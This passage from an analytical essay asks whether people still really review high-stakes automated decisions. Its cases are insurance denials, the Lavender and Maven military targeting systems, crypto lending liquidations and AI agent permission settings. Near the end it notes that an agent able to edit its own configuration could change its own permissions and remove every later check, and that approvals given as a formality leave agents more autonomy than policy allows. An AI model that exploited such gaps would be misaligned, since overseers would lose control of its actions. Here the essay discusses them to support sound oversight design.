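More is at stake in the litigation over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used it for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people. Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to the complaint his family and others filed in November 2023, UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy in a nursing home. The family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month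 until he died the following year.

The news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth had set its staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the tool's prediction, or about five hours on a 20-day stay. Former employees said they risked discipline if they strayed from the target. If so, they risked discipline for using their formal power to disagree with the tool. UnitedHealth replied that the tool only guides care planning and that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria.

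The plaintiffs' figure of about 90% for the tool's error rate is the share of appeals that patients win. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, presumably those with the strongest cases, so the successful appeals prove errors in only about 0.18% of denials. The error rate among the other denials is unknown. Figures from the health research group KFF are more informative, though they cover all Medicare Advantage insurers and don't isolate nH Predict. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the requests for advance approval that these insurers had denied, and won 81.7% of those appeals at least in part. The insurers therefore fully or partly reversed about 9.6% of their denials, and the error rate for the whole market is at least that high.

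No court has decided whether UnitedHealth's doctors exercised real judgement. The judge found that federal Medicare law overrides several of the state-law claims but let the breach-of-contract claims continue, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). Those claims rest on the plan documents, which told members that clinicians would make coverage decisions, as Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*. A lawsuit over Cigna's PXDX has survived in part for a similar reason, since those plans promised a decision by a medical director.

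The evidence may come out soon. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. They include internal records on whether UnitedHealth designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. At a hearing on September 1, the court extended the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to October 14, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). Unlike outsiders, those experts could determine, for example, how often doctors departed from the prediction and what happened to the ones who did.

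### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts by six unnamed intelligence officers of how the army chose people to bomb in Gaza. The officers described a system called Lavender that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled a known militant. Fortune (2024), which summarized the accounts but could not verify them, reported that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew the system was right only about 90% of the time.

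The officers said that early in the war, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring anyone to check why the system had selected a person or to look at the raw intelligence. Longreads (2024) reports that the officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. One officer, also quoted by Common Dreams, said he handled dozens of targets a day and added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

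If those figures are right, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. Checking that the target is a man would catch the women marked by mistake and almost nobody else. Under the test, the reviewers had too little time, no required access to the evidence, and the ability to overrule only one kind of error.

The IDF, Israel's army, rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and said the "system" was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of each strike's military advantage and expected civilian harm. The statement mostly describes rules and gives no figures for how long analysts spent or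 how many targets they rejected, so it doesn't directly answer the claim about 20 seconds. Even with these directives, analysts could have had too many targets to examine each one independently.

Analysts' wages probably don't explain why the reviews were so short. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper examination took half an hour and cost $60 an hour. Checking all 37,000 people would take 18,500 hours, about a month's work for 110 analysts, and cost $1.1 million. If the analysts caught 80% of the errors, that would be about $375 per error caught. A shortage of analysts' time in the first weeks of the war is a more likely reason. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, lists pressure to create and approve large numbers of targets among the likely reasons for such shallow review. Unlike a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile,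 officers approving strikes on people in their homes could often have waited, because the deadline came largely from the army's own demand for targets.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They said military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting software, had recommended it as a target. Maven had cut the time needed to draw up a target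 list from hours to minutes, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much.

A person apparently approved the strike, but what that person could know matters more. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had approved it, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that humans always make the final decision on a target, according to Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

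The school's land had once been part of a military compound. For years, satellite images had shown a playground, as well as walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base. According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, some analysts had noticed, but nobody had updated the main targeting database. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* places the fault with people, and notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared new satellite images with old ones. This is an example of Ghanem's covariance, because the software and the reviewers relied on the same stale record. They were therefore likely to be wrong about the same building, and more time with that record would not have helped.

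Other checks might have caught the error. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform carried repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence, and that these were ignored for "expediency". Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site either, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) had reported in March that the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's program for reducing such harm in 2025. The Pentagon thus kept the final human approval but removed some of the work that informed it.

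How long anyone spent on each target is unknown. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that American forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. At 400 targets a day, a single team working around the clock would have had 3.6 minutes for each, and twenty teams dividing the work would have had 72 minutes. The rate at which reviewers reject Maven's suggestions would be more informative, but the military hasn't published it. Tech Brew reports that in American military tests up to 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has probably improved since. But if it were still wrong 40% of the time and reviewers overruled it on 4% of identifications, they would be catching at most a tenth of its errors.

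Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Central Command has since tightened its procedures and added more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could help if the new software compares the records with recent images, because its errors would then differ from those of the database. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that commanders had gone months without ordering the usual review of the intelligence behind the strike, and in late October the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

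### What the institutions saved

The review hours for these signatures are easy to estimate in three of the cases. Ten minutes is an arbitrary figure for a brief but real examination.

| Case | Decisions | Time for each | Total time | Total at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GMAC employee, one month | 10,000 | About 1 minute | 167 hours | 1,667 hours |
| Cigna's doctors, two months | 300,000 | 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 50,000 hours |
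| Lavender's list, as the officers described it | 37,000 | 20 seconds | 206 hours | 6,167 hours |

Cigna would have needed about 150 more full-time doctors to give each claim ten minutes. It had a strong financial reason not to hire them, because other people bore the cost of wrong denials. Lenders and armies also passed most of the harm from their errors to others, even when the stakes for those people were high.

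These cases contradict the simple claim that people keep reviewing decisions above some level of stakes. They are weaker evidence against the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who would look for other safeguards. In mortgage lending and at Cigna, little else checked individual decisions until the person harmed objected. In Minab, some other safeguards existed, but the military had weakened or ignored them.

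This evidence varies in quality. The affidavits are sworn testimony and Cigna's figures come from its own documents, but the claims about nH Predict are unproven and the army disputes the account of Lavender. Journalists and lawyers also find the worst cases first, and careful review doesn't make the news, so nobody can infer from these cases how common nominal sign-off is.

Courts and regulators corrected some of the abuses, mainly where an existing rule required a real decision and the victims could sue. American homeowners had such a rule and could sue, but the families in Gaza and Minab have no comparable way to hold the militaries liable.

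### What the law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, usually with a right to ask for human intervention. A company might escape the rule by having an employee click a button, since the decision would then not be "solely" automated. Anticipating this, Europe's data protection authorities wrote in their guidelines that the reviewer's involvement must be meaningful and not a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

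The EU's Court of Justice closed another way around the rule in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court handling the case had observed that an insufficient score almost always leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. This comes close to the fourth sign in the test, because it depends on how far the person's decision follows the machine's. But the court set no percentage, so a lender that overruled one score in ten would not know whether it still counted as drawing strongly on the scores.

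Courts have also applied the idea to reviewers inside a single company. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated decision, because the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. The test in Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement". None of these rules sets a minimum review time.

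American states regulate health insurers more specifically. When Cigna was signing denials in batches, many states already required a company doctor to review any denial made on medical grounds. Some Cigna executives had wondered whether the system was legal, but the company's lawyers approved it, according to ProPublica. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible. These states therefore already required a doctor to decide, but lacked a way to detect denials that no doctor had actually decided.

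Newer laws are stricter about who decides. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting AI deny care on medical grounds and has required a licensed clinician competent in the relevant field to make the decision. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and to use independent medical judgement. Approving a batch of 50 denials in ten seconds would break the Arizona rule, but neither state sets a minimum review time, so an insurer that gave its doctors 30 seconds for each denial could argue that it complied. The time limits that insurers do face are usually maximums. Medicare Advantage plans, for example, must answer urgent requests within 72 hours and, since January 2026, most others within seven days.

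US Defense Department policy on autonomous weapons is no more exact. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't set a minimum time for that judgment. Maven is also not itself a weapon, since it recommends targets to people.

The EU's AI Act goes a little further for software that identifies people from a distance by their face or another physical trait. It generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it sets no minimum time for each review, so each could still approve the match in a second.

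American law limits the pace of one kind of human check. In 1987, the Wall Street Journal reported that overworked laboratory staff were missing signs of cervical cancer on slides. Congress passed a law the next year, and the rules that followed let one person examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours. The limit is lower for anyone who works less than an eight-hour day, so the average is at least 4.8 minutes per slide. The cap can't make staff look carefully, but laboratories must also recheck at least 10% of the cervical samples that staff report as normal. The rechecks give laboratories a running estimate of how much those staff miss and can reveal who isn't looking carefully. Under the same cap, Cigna would have needed about 29 doctors to sign the 121,000 denials that one doctor signed in two months.

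## Blockchain contracts that move money with no one to approve

Blockchain lending programs can force the sale of a borrower's collateral within seconds, whether it is worth $100 or $100 million, and normally nobody can undo the sale. An insurer whose doctors sign denials in seconds still requires a person to sign, but the designers of these programs left out human approval and advertised its absence.

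### Lending without a loan officer

A blockchain is a record of who owns what, kept jointly by many computers. The computers add transactions in batches called blocks, and no single computer can change an old entry. Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, has its own coin, called ether. It also stores smart contracts, which are programs that move assets automatically when their conditions are met. Anyone can send a smart contract an instruction, and the contract carries out whatever its code allows.

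A smart contract can read only what is already on the blockchain, so it relies on an oracle, a service that publishes outside information there, such as the price of ether.

Lending contracts need those prices to value collateral. A borrower must deposit coins worth more than the loan, usually to raise cash without selling them or to bet with borrowed money that their price will rise. Lenders can't identify the borrower to sue for repayment, so the coins are their only protection. If the coins' value falls too close to the debt, the contract lets outsiders force a sale, called a liquidation.

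Designers had three reasons to leave out a reviewer. Borrower and lender are strangers, and both would have to trust the reviewer. A review would also take time, and these markets trade all night and move fastest when there is most to review. Finally, a person who could stop a wrong liquidation could also stop a correct one, as a favour or under pressure. Lenders accept anonymous borrowers partly because nobody is supposed to have that power. For this reason, *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) treats any emergency power as a standing cost, which a system bears even if nobody uses the power.

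### One liquidation and the ones it can cause

Suppose a borrower deposits 10 coins at $2,000 each and borrows $14,000. The contract has a liquidation threshold of 80%, so the debt may not exceed 80% of the value of the coins. With N coins, a debt D and a threshold θ, liquidation becomes possible below a price of

P* = D / (θN) = $14,000 / (0.8 × 10) = $1,750.

That is a drop of 12.5%. At $1,740, a trader's bot detects the loan and repays $7,000 of the debt. In return, the contract gives it coins worth, say, 5% more, or $7,350. The borrower now owes $7,000 against 5.78 coins, and the loan is safe until the price falls to about $1,515. The borrower has paid the bot $350 and no longer owns 4.22 coins, whose price might have recovered the next day.

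The lenders lose nothing if somebody liquidates the loan before the price reaches $1,400, when the coins are worth only as much as the debt. A reviewer who took an hour would be in time on most days, but not on a day like March 12, 2020, when ether fell by more than 40% within hours. Bots are much faster. *Liquidations* (2020), a study of the lending platform Compound, found that 26% of liquidations in 2019 happened in the same block in which they became possible, and 70% in 2020. A block then took about 13 seconds. One account with more than $3 million of ether as collateral fell about $20 short of the threshold for a single block and was not liquidated.

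Bots usually sell the coins they take, which can push the price down and expose other loans. Suppose each $1 fall in the price makes m more coins liable to liquidation, and each coin sold lowers the price by i dollars. An initial fall of x dollars then grows to

x / (1 − mi),

provided mi is below 1. If m is 500 coins and i is a tenth of a cent, mi is 0.5. Bad news that takes $100 off the price forces the sale of 50,000 coins, which takes off another $50, and so on until the price has fallen by $200. If mi reaches 1, the fall continues until the loans run out or new buyers arrive. With the price at $1,900, the borrower in the example could survive the bad news but not the forced sales of other people's coins.

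Debts can also become more expensive to repay. Many borrowers owe stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth one dollar, and have to buy them to repay a loan. Borrowers who bought them during the March 2020 crash paid a premium of about 10%, according to a later update to *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (2019).

### The theft that Ethereum reversed

Ethereum's promise that nobody could undo a transaction lasted less than a year. The DAO was an investment fund that held its money in a smart contract. The contract paid out withdrawals before it updated the investor's balance, so in June 2016 an attacker withdrew the same money repeatedly. Fortune (2026) puts the loss at roughly $60 million, when all of Ethereum was worth about $1.5 billion.

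Fortune (2016) reported that no authority could simply return the ether. A group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood rescued some of the fund by taking it before the thief could. The fund's code also kept the thief from spending the ether for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate what to do. On July 20, most of the network switched to new software that took the ether back for the investors, a change of rules called a hard fork. A minority refused and kept the old record running as Ethereum Classic, where the thief's coins remained valid.

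The delay in The DAO's code gave people time to learn that the withdrawals were a theft before the loss became permanent, as Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting would predict. But a fork requires thousands of people to agree, and Ethereum's users have not used another one to reverse later losses. They did not agree on a rescue in 2017, when a faulty wallet program locked up more than 500,000 ether.

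### Collateral sold for nothing

MakerDAO issues a stablecoin called Dai to people who deposit collateral. In 2020 it liquidated failing loans by auction, with bots called keepers bidding in Dai. When the price of ether collapsed that March, heavy demand on Ethereum raised fees sharply and delayed transactions. Many keepers' bids never arrived, and a few bidders won auctions with offers close to zero. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) puts the collateral they took at about $8 million. The security firm PeckShield counted $8.32 million sold for 0 Dai, a figure cited in *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020).

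Congestion was only part of the problem. *StableSims* (2022) explains that keepers had to hold enough Dai to bid and then lock it up for several blocks, so even working bots could run out. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) attributes the problem to bots that malfunctioned when the price fell so far. It also calculates that MakerDAO's liquidators made $13.13 million that month, far above their usual profit.

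Any person asked to approve the sale of a large amount of ether for nothing would have refused. Unlike with a car's brakes, even a slow reviewer could have prevented much of the harm, because waiting would have been better than selling for zero. MakerDAO responded by changing the auction settings rather than adding a reviewer. It later replaced the auctions with ones that start at a high price, taken from an oracle, and lower it until somebody accepts. If the price drops too far, the auction stops until a keeper restarts it. That rule blocks zero bids at any hour and at almost no cost.

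Borrowers bore most of the loss. MakerDAO's token holders, who vote on its rules, decided later that year not to compensate them.

### October 2025

On October 10, 2025, the US government announced new tariffs on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices collapsed. Traders had more than $19 billion of positions liquidated within 24 hours, the largest total on record, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). That figure is the size of the positions, not the money lost. Most were perpetual futures rather than loans from smart contracts. Perpetual futures are bets on a coin's price that never expire and that traders make largely with borrowed money. The data firm CoinGlass recorded more than half of the total on Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain, and most of the rest on exchanges run by companies, such as Bybit and Binance.

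A company that runs an exchange holds its customers' money and sets its own rules. Its software liquidates without human review, like a smart contract, but its managers can compensate customers afterwards. Binance, the largest exchange, had valued some collateral at prices from its own market, where a few tokens briefly traded far below their price elsewhere. It later paid affected customers about $283 million. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) points out that Binance has stopped publishing records of individual liquidations, so outsiders can check little of this.

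When losing traders on Hyperliquid ran out of money and nobody would take over their positions, the exchange balanced its books by closing winning traders' positions without giving them a say. This is called auto-deleveraging. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts about $2.05 billion of positions closed this way on October 10, with many accounts hit within one five-minute window. Hyperliquid's public record is detailed enough, though, for *Autodeleveraging* (2025) to reconstruct roughly how much the exchange took from the winners, which nobody could do for Binance.

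On-chain lenders played a much smaller part in the episode. Stani Kulechov, founder of the lending platform Aave, said it had liquidated a record $180 million of collateral in an hour without human intervention. That is less than 1% of the $19 billion.

People watching the market probably could not have prepared. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) compares seven cascades and looks for a warning sign in the hours before each one, which is that prices take increasingly long to settle after small disturbances. Five cascades showed this sign, but the one in October 2025 did not. The study also describes that day's chain reaction as subcritical, which corresponds to mi below 1 in the formula above. The forced sales made the fall worse, but they could not have sustained it without the tariff news and the traders who sold by choice.

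### An automated agent's first update

In October 2025 the prices were real. On March 10, 2026, Aave liquidated borrowers at a price that was wrong.

The borrowers had pledged wstETH, a token that earns interest and was then worth about 1.23 ether. Aave lets people borrow ether worth nearly as much as their wstETH because the two prices move together. Even a small error in the price of wstETH is therefore dangerous. To stop an attacker from inflating the token's price and borrowing against it, Aave caps the exchange rate it will accept. The cap is a past exchange rate plus an allowance for growth since the date of that rate.

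Chaos Labs, a company that manages risk for Aave, had built an automated agent to keep the cap up to date. In its first update, the agent tried to raise the past rate from 1.1572 to 1.2282, the actual rate one week before the update. The contract allows that number to rise by only 3% every three days, so it stopped at 1.1919. The date had no such limit and changed to one week before the update, as planned. The contract therefore treated 1.1919 as last week's rate and calculated a cap of about 1.1939. *Post-Mortem*, the account on Aave's forum, reports that this lowered the token's value by about 2.85% and led to the liquidation of 10,938 wstETH across 34 accounts.

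LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), a report by another firm that Aave partly funds, counts 47 liquidations by bots in two minutes. The bots seized $27.6 million of collateral, and borrowers lost about $1.03 million. All the loans had been safe at the true price. People corrected the price a little over four hours later, after almost all the damage had been done.

No one had to review the update before it took effect, and Aave's voters had authorised the agent only about two hours earlier. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, a reply on the forum, calls the fault reproducible and argues that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed it. LlamaRisk asked for the power to co-sign important updates and for a study of the worst each agent could do within its limits.

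Whether a person should check every update is less obvious. If an expert's check costs $200 and an error costs $1.03 million, a perfect check pays for itself when more than about one update in 5,000 is wrong. Chaos Labs said in its *Post-Mortem*, a reply to the forum, that its systems had made thousands of updates without incident. On that record, checking every update would cost roughly as much as it saved. But the first update by a new agent, to a number that nobody had changed for over a year, was much more likely to be wrong than a routine one.

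Chaos Labs accepted responsibility and promised an automatic test that blocks any cap below the current rate. It also said people would step in when the agent could not reach the true figure in a few steps. It was wary of a switch to pause liquidations after a sudden fall, because the cap must sometimes go below the market rate to guard against a manipulated price. The repayment plan it described used about 141 recovered ether and took the rest from Aave's treasury, with no mention of a payment by Chaos Labs. If that was the final arrangement, the firm that decided how thoroughly to test the agent bore little of the direct loss.

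A similar error followed on September 4, when an oracle briefly sent wrong prices to Vesu, a smaller lender. Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026) reports that 47 loans were affected. Vesu said, correctly, that its own contracts had worked as intended.

### Who can step in

In many smart contracts, a company, a committee or a vote of token holders can change the code or its settings. To limit that power, designers commonly add a time delay so that users can examine a change and withdraw their money before it takes effect. This delay is the closest thing in blockchain finance to human review in the strict sense, but it applies to changes in the rules, not to individual payments.

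A delay does little to stop a thief, so designers have also added emergency powers. Elem and Talmon examined 705 losses between 2016 and 2026 and judged that an emergency power could in theory have helped in 601 of them. People used such powers in 130 cases. For 52 cases, the researchers verified who acted and how quickly.

| Who can act | Cases | Typical time to contain the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
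| A few people with keys | 38 | About 30 minutes | Tether and Circle, which issue dollar tokens, freezing an account |
| A council with defined powers | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | Radiant Capital's council pausing its lending in 2024 |
| A vote or an agreement across the network | 5 | Days to weeks | Gnosis Chain's fork to recover $9.4 million in 2025 |

The incidents in which people intervened involved much larger sums. There were 130 of them, totaling $7.51 billion, or about $58 million each, while the other 471 averaged roughly $4.4 million. This fits the idea that high stakes bring people back into the decision, although large systems may also be more likely to have an emergency power.

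The November 2025 theft from the exchange Balancer shows the value of being able to pause a contract. Balancer had given its contracts a pause button that expired after a fixed period, so that users could eventually rely on rules that nobody could suspend. Nobody could stop the attack in pools where that period had run out, but in newer pools with the same kind of code, the button still worked and contained the loss there. Balancer's latest version has a standing emergency committee.

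Stopping a whole blockchain is more drastic than pausing one application. When a thief exploited BNB Chain in October 2022, in an attack estimated at $570 million, the operators of its computers halted the chain, which blocked everyone else's transactions too. In May 2025, a thief took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's operators froze $162 million of it by refusing to process transactions from the thief's addresses, and 90.9% of the voting stake later approved taking the money back. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains in which 16 already had a way to freeze funds and another 19 could add one with small changes.

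Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, gives emergency powers to an elected Security Council, which used them twice in 2026. In April the council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from the $292 million Kelp DAO theft, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). In late October, after hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the council briefly replaced one of Arbitrum's central contracts, used the new version to move coins out of an address linked to the thieves, and then restored the old version. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) explains that only a vote can now release those coins, in a process Binance expected to take about 49 days. By December the vote had passed its quorum of 150 million tokens, with 160.6 million in favour (CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB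 hits quorum* (2026)).

The council can therefore move coins without their holder's key, which a blockchain is supposed to prevent. In *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the forum thread on the April freeze, one participant supported the decision but complained that no published criteria govern when the council may do this.

Emergency powers are often used too late or can't reach the money at all. After the Binance theft, Tether and Circle froze about $1.8 billion of their own tokens within 40 minutes, but the thieves still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them (Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026)). In its *Security Incident Update*, Binance put the total frozen at about $3 billion and promised to cover all losses itself. Smaller victims do worse, as Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies*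 (2026) reports. The security firm Blockaid studied 60 attacks worth $1.18 billion and found that victims got back 0.8% of the money and that thieves moved it in a median of 17 minutes. Even when only a few people hold the keys, they typically need about 30 minutes to act.

The power to stop an attack faster requires more trust in fewer people. Elem and Talmon compare the options by adding the ongoing cost of that trust to the expected damage from attacks. The expected damage is the chance of each kind of attack multiplied by the harm it would do, which includes both the losses before somebody stops it and the disruption from stopping it. Suppose an attack drains $1 million a minute and has a 2% chance of happening in a given year. Keyholders who respond in 30 minutes would save $45 million compared with a council that takes 75 minutes, or $900,000 a year on average. A designer should still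 prefer the council if relying on a few keyholders, who might be hacked or bribed, costs more than that. Elem and Talmon concede that nobody can measure this cost with much confidence.

Another approach is to replace human review with an automatic check before each transaction takes effect. Since January 2026, a network called Linea has been able to simulate every transaction and drop any that breaks a rule set by the network's applications. One rule forbids a single transaction from turning a healthy loan into one that bots can liquidate. A similar rule might have stopped Aave's faulty update, though it would also have to let genuine price falls through.

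### Whether this counts against the optimists

Blockchain lending is a counterexample to the claim that people keep reviewing decisions above some level of stakes, because the code has no human review step for loans of any size. On the night of December 4, 2026, bots liquidated three Aave loans backed by 31,636 ether, worth about $45 million, in two hours. If the price had dropped about another 2%, they would also have liquidated three more borrowers with about $297 million of ether between them (EconoTimes' *Three Positions on Aave Liquidated, Involving 31,636 Ether (ETH)* (2026)).

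This evidence counts for less against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect safeguards other than human review. A lending contract can do only a few things and requires collateral worth more than the loan, and its designers usually tightened the rules after large losses. Issuers that kept human discretion have also not lost out to competitors. Tether and Circle issue the two largest dollar tokens, and both can freeze any holder's tokens.

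However, people resumed intervening mainly to deal with thefts. For liquidations, MakerDAO and Chaos Labs mostly replaced a bad rule with a better one, and borrowers still have nobody they can ask for extra time. At Aave, automation had spread from the loans to the settings that govern them. A careful person might have caught the agent's mistake, but people had also left the number unchanged for more than a year.

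Blockchain finance is weak evidence about what institutions will do to people who have no choice, because its borrowers choose to take part. A borrower on Aave picks the terms, can usually repay early and keeps the gains if prices rise, whereas the patients whose claims Cigna denied never agreed to a review of 1.2 seconds. But not everyone affected consented, and borrowers could not check everything they agreed to. Forced sales lower the price for people who never borrowed, and even a borrower who had read every line of Aave's contracts in March 2026 could not have inspected the agent that set the price, because Chaos Labs had not opened its code to outsiders.

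## What AI agents are now allowed to do without approval

Aave's voters let Chaos Labs' agent change a few settings within fixed limits. The AI agents that companies now use for programming, customer service and finance can take many more kinds of action, from reading a file to paying a supplier, and someone has to decide which actions need a person's approval. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, those permissions should get tighter as the stakes rise.

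### Permission settings

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that nobody can approve every action in a long task. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and that agents need fewer approvals once they have proved reliable.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that users of its Claude apps can allow an action, block it or require approval for it. A user might let Claude read a calendar but make it ask before sending an invitation. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents run scientific computing jobs. The agents can read logs and edit files in the user's own project folders without asking, but they need approval to submit a job or to write anywhere else in the user's home directory. The designers restricted writing elsewhere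 in the home directory because an agent that could edit its own configuration might change its own permissions, which would do no damage by itself but could remove every later check.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power.

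However, a permission setting shows only what is supposed to happen. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if people approve actions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy allows. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests. Its programming agent, Claude Code, therefore has a Plan Mode, in which the user approves a whole plan before work begins. A person can read one plan more carefully than many separate requests, but the approval covers only the actions anticipated in the plan.

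### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines what agents do, using a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. Customers use the API to connect their own software to Claude. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running code or sending a message. Claude read each call in context and estimated the task's complexity, the action's risk and whether a person was involved.

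By these estimates, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 73% had a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% were irreversible.

The 73% is an upper limit on human involvement. When Anthropic's staff checked some of the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found that nobody was involved, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. For example, it could mistake a message from a member of the public, which the agent was only moderating, for human involvement in the agent's work. Involvement is also looser than human review, since it doesn't require anyone to examine the action before it takes effect. But some customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see.

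About 8,000 of the sampled actions were irreversible. Anthropic's report gives no figure for how many of those had a person involved, which is what the optimists and their critics disagree about. A person was involved in 73% of all sampled actions, but that could be true whether people were involved in all 8,000 or none. Many of the 8,000 may also have been low-stakes, since Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.

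Anthropic also had Claude score each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy (how independently the agent was working), then averaged the scores within each group of similar actions.

| Type of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
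| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Monitoring whether a computer system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

In these examples, agents have less autonomy when more can go wrong, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Anthropic chose the examples as extreme cases, so they may exaggerate the pattern. Across all the groups, Anthropic found few that combined high risk with high autonomy. This is limited evidence for the pattern, because few actions of any kind were risky, so the combination would be rare even if users ignored risk when they set permissions. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it suspects many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

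### Why complexity is different from stakes

Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run).

The amount of work a task involves (its complexity) doesn't determine how much is lost if it goes wrong (its stakes), so this does not necessarily contradict what the optimists predict. An agent may need thousands of steps to write a compiler, but a programmer can test the result and throw it away if it fails, whereas an agent can delete a company's customer records with one command.

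Anthropic suggests two reasons for the difference. One is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If each approval takes ten seconds, approving six steps takes a minute and approving 600 takes an hour and 40 minutes. The other is that experienced users tend to give agents more freedom and may also bring them harder tasks. Neither reason concerns stakes, but a dangerous command may be less likely to get its own check when it is one of 600 steps.

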